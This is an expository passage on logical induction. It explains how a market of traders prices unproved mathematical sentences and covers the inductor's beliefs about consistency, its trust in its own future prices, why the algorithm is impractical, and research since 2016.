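On day 100, the price of "machine 100 stops" is already 92 cents, although the proof won't appear until day 10,000. If the price of "machine n stops" on day n stayed at 90 cents, a trader could buy one share, collect a dollar when the proof appeared, and then buy another. It would gain 10 cents each time and never risk more than 90 cents, so it would exploit the prices.

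The sentence "G stops within 2ⁿ steps" is false for every n, and running G for 2ⁿ steps gives a refutation from the axioms. A trader could profit by selling shares in these sentences if their prices stayed above zero. The same argument works for functions that grow much faster than 2ⁿ, because a sentence can refer to a huge number of steps without anyone having to calculate the number.

The price of "G stops" doesn't approach zero. If it did, a trader could buy one share when the price fell below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on, spending at most $1 in total but collecting an unlimited number of shares. The axioms never rule out that G stops, so some labelling always makes each share worth $1, and the trader would exploit the prices. By this argument, a logical inductor never becomes certain of anything its axioms leave open.

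So the inductor's probability for Goldbach's conjecture stays below 1, however many even numbers pass the test. In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman proposed the opposite requirement, that the probability of a general claim should approach 1 as the confirmed cases come to include every case. But Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that no computable method can meet this requirement if its limiting probabilities are also weakly coherent and allow doubt about unproved sentences.

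Many questions have no pattern that a fast program can find. Suppose the inductor prices "this digit of π is a 7" for a series of digits so far along that no trader can predict them. The price on day n approaches 10 cents, the estimate that ordinary probability theory ruled out. Each price later moves to $0 or $1 if the inductor runs long enough to learn the digit.

### Beliefs about consistency

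A logical inductor that uses Peano arithmetic can also assign probabilities to claims about the consistency of its axioms. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if the axioms are consistent, then for any computable function f, the probability the inductor assigns on day n to "no proof of at most f(n) symbols ends in a contradiction" approaches 1 as n grows. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, describes this as learning to trust the deductive process for any specified finite period.

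This doesn't contradict Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Each of these claims covers finitely many proofs, so checking them all gives a proof of the claim in Peano arithmetic. The inductor becomes confident before that check is complete. The axioms neither prove nor refute the unrestricted claim "Peano arithmetic is consistent", so the probability the inductor assigns to it converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

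The result also holds for other consistent theories, including stronger ones such as standard set theory. If a program quickly generates a sequence of inconsistent theories, the probability assigned to "theory n is inconsistent" on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if the shortest contradictions are extremely long. An agent that assumed consistency until it found a contradiction would keep trusting each of these theories for much longer.

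Assigning probabilities is as close as the theory comes to determining whether anything in an agent's beliefs counts against them. The agent could assign a probability to "my premises contain a contradiction" and lower it as similar sets of premises turned out to be consistent. But it still couldn't confirm that its own premises are consistent in every case where they are.

### Trusting its own prices

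A logical inductor can price sentences about its own prices. One example is "on day n, the price of this sentence is below 80 cents". If the price is 70 cents, the sentence is true and a share is worth $1, but if the price is 90 cents, the sentence is false and a share is worth nothing. With one such sentence for each day, the price on day n approaches 80 cents as n grows, so closely that no trader can predict which side it will fall on. This is possible because traders have to change their orders gradually as the price changes. A trader who could buy at every price below 80 cents and sell at every price from 80 cents up would profit at any price.

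The inductor also trusts its future prices. In the limit, today's price of a sentence equals the price that the inductor expects to set later. A stronger theorem says roughly that, if the inductor assumes that its later probability for φ will be above p, its present probability for φ is at least about p:

Pr(φ | later probability of φ > p) ≳ p

For example, suppose an inductor currently assigns a theorem a low probability. If it conditions on tomorrow's calculations raising that probability above 95%, it assigns the theorem a probability of at least about 95%.

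Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this trust, because the theorem limits what a system can prove, and the trust is only an approximate relation between probabilities. The approximation also matters for paradoxical sentences. Let φ be "tomorrow I will assign this sentence a probability below 50%". If the inductor assumes that tomorrow's probability will be exactly 50%, it concludes that φ is false, so it should not adopt that 50% as its own probability for φ. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing the sharp condition that tomorrow's probability is above p with one that takes effect gradually.

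This is a weaker form of the trust that a valve controller needed to approve its successor. The theorem covers the same inductor's later prices. A high price for "opening the valve is safe" is also not a proof that it is safe, so a controller that accepts only proofs would still face the original problem.

### Can an agent use the prices today?

The algorithm is far too slow to run on realistic problems. To cap losses and set prices, it compares every way of labelling the sentences that traders mention as true or false. With 100 sentences there can be 2¹⁰⁰ labellings, or about 10³⁰, and it must also search through possible prices. A user also cannot direct the algorithm to concentrate on one question, such as Goldbach's conjecture. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the running time as "abysmal" and do not intend the algorithm for practical use.

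A faster computer would not solve the next problem, which is that nobody can calculate when the prices become good. Suppose a program could calculate, for every sentence φ and margin ε, a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε if φ is provable. We could then decide whether any φ is provable by running two searches at once:

1. Search for a proof of φ.
2. Search for a margin ε and a day after the calculated one when the price of φ is 1 − ε or less.

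If φ is provable, the first search succeeds and the second never does. If φ isn't provable, its price settles below 1, so the second search succeeds. No program can decide provability in arithmetic, so no program can calculate when each price will settle. Like OSCAR's provisional verdicts, a price eventually settles, but the agent can't in general tell when.

The logical induction criterion places no restriction on any particular day's prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor still meets the criterion if we replace its prices on finitely many days with arbitrary ones. If an agent has to decide today whether to shut down a long calculation, and the price of "it will finish this week" is 3 cents, the criterion alone gives the agent no reason to rely on that price.

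The algorithm does provide a guarantee for each day, but a very weak one. The combined trader gains less than $1, and its other parts can lose at most $2, so trader k with budget b contributes less than $3. The algorithm multiplies the trader's trades by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, so before that scaling the trader can gain almost 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars. For trader 100 with a budget of $1, this is about 7.6 × 10³⁰ dollars. If the trader makes 10 cents from each bad price, the guarantee allows about 8 × 10³¹ bad prices.

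Traders can also take a long time to profit from a mistake. In the Goldbach example, the trader that buys one share at a time at 90 cents could buy on days 2, 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. It would receive its fifth proof on day 4,294,967,296, bringing its total profit to 50 cents. A trader that held more shares at once would profit sooner, but no computable schedule covers every pattern.

An agent that needs a probability today may do better to use its record of how similar searches turned out.

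### Work since 2016

Garrabrant and colleagues suggested making the idea practical by choosing a narrow subject, using only a small collection of very fast traders, and finding approximate prices with standard optimisation methods. Whether the result would learn logical patterns well was left as an open empirical question. They hoped it would develop as ensemble methods did. Those methods combine the predictions of several models and often work well, although their ideal version is uncomputable. A Python version of the original algorithm is now available, but its purpose is to explain the theory.

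Later theoretical work has looked at bets on sentences that no finite calculation can confirm or refute. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) gives a simple example in which checking the sentence on the numbers up to t, for larger and larger t, settles the bet wrongly. "Some number is at least as large as every number" is false of the whole numbers, but it is true of the numbers up to t, because t is the largest. The bet would therefore pay out at every stage as if the sentence were true. The paper also proves that no similarly direct computable method works in general.

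Another approach estimates a quantity from arguments about it. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) belongs to a line of research that presumes two quantities are independent unless there is an argument that they are related. It contrasts this with logical induction, which gives more weight to algorithms that have predicted well so far. If an estimate comes from an argument, an agent that records what its beliefs depend on can store the argument and revise the estimate when part of it fails. A logical inductor's price combines the trades of many programs and doesn't come with an argument that the agent could store.

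*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents logical induction as "one answer" to how an agent should assign probabilities to statements it has neither proved nor disproved. The theorems about logical induction support it as an account of how good reasoning about such statements could look in the long run. They don't show that a fast approximation would share its properties, so a designer would have to test that separately.
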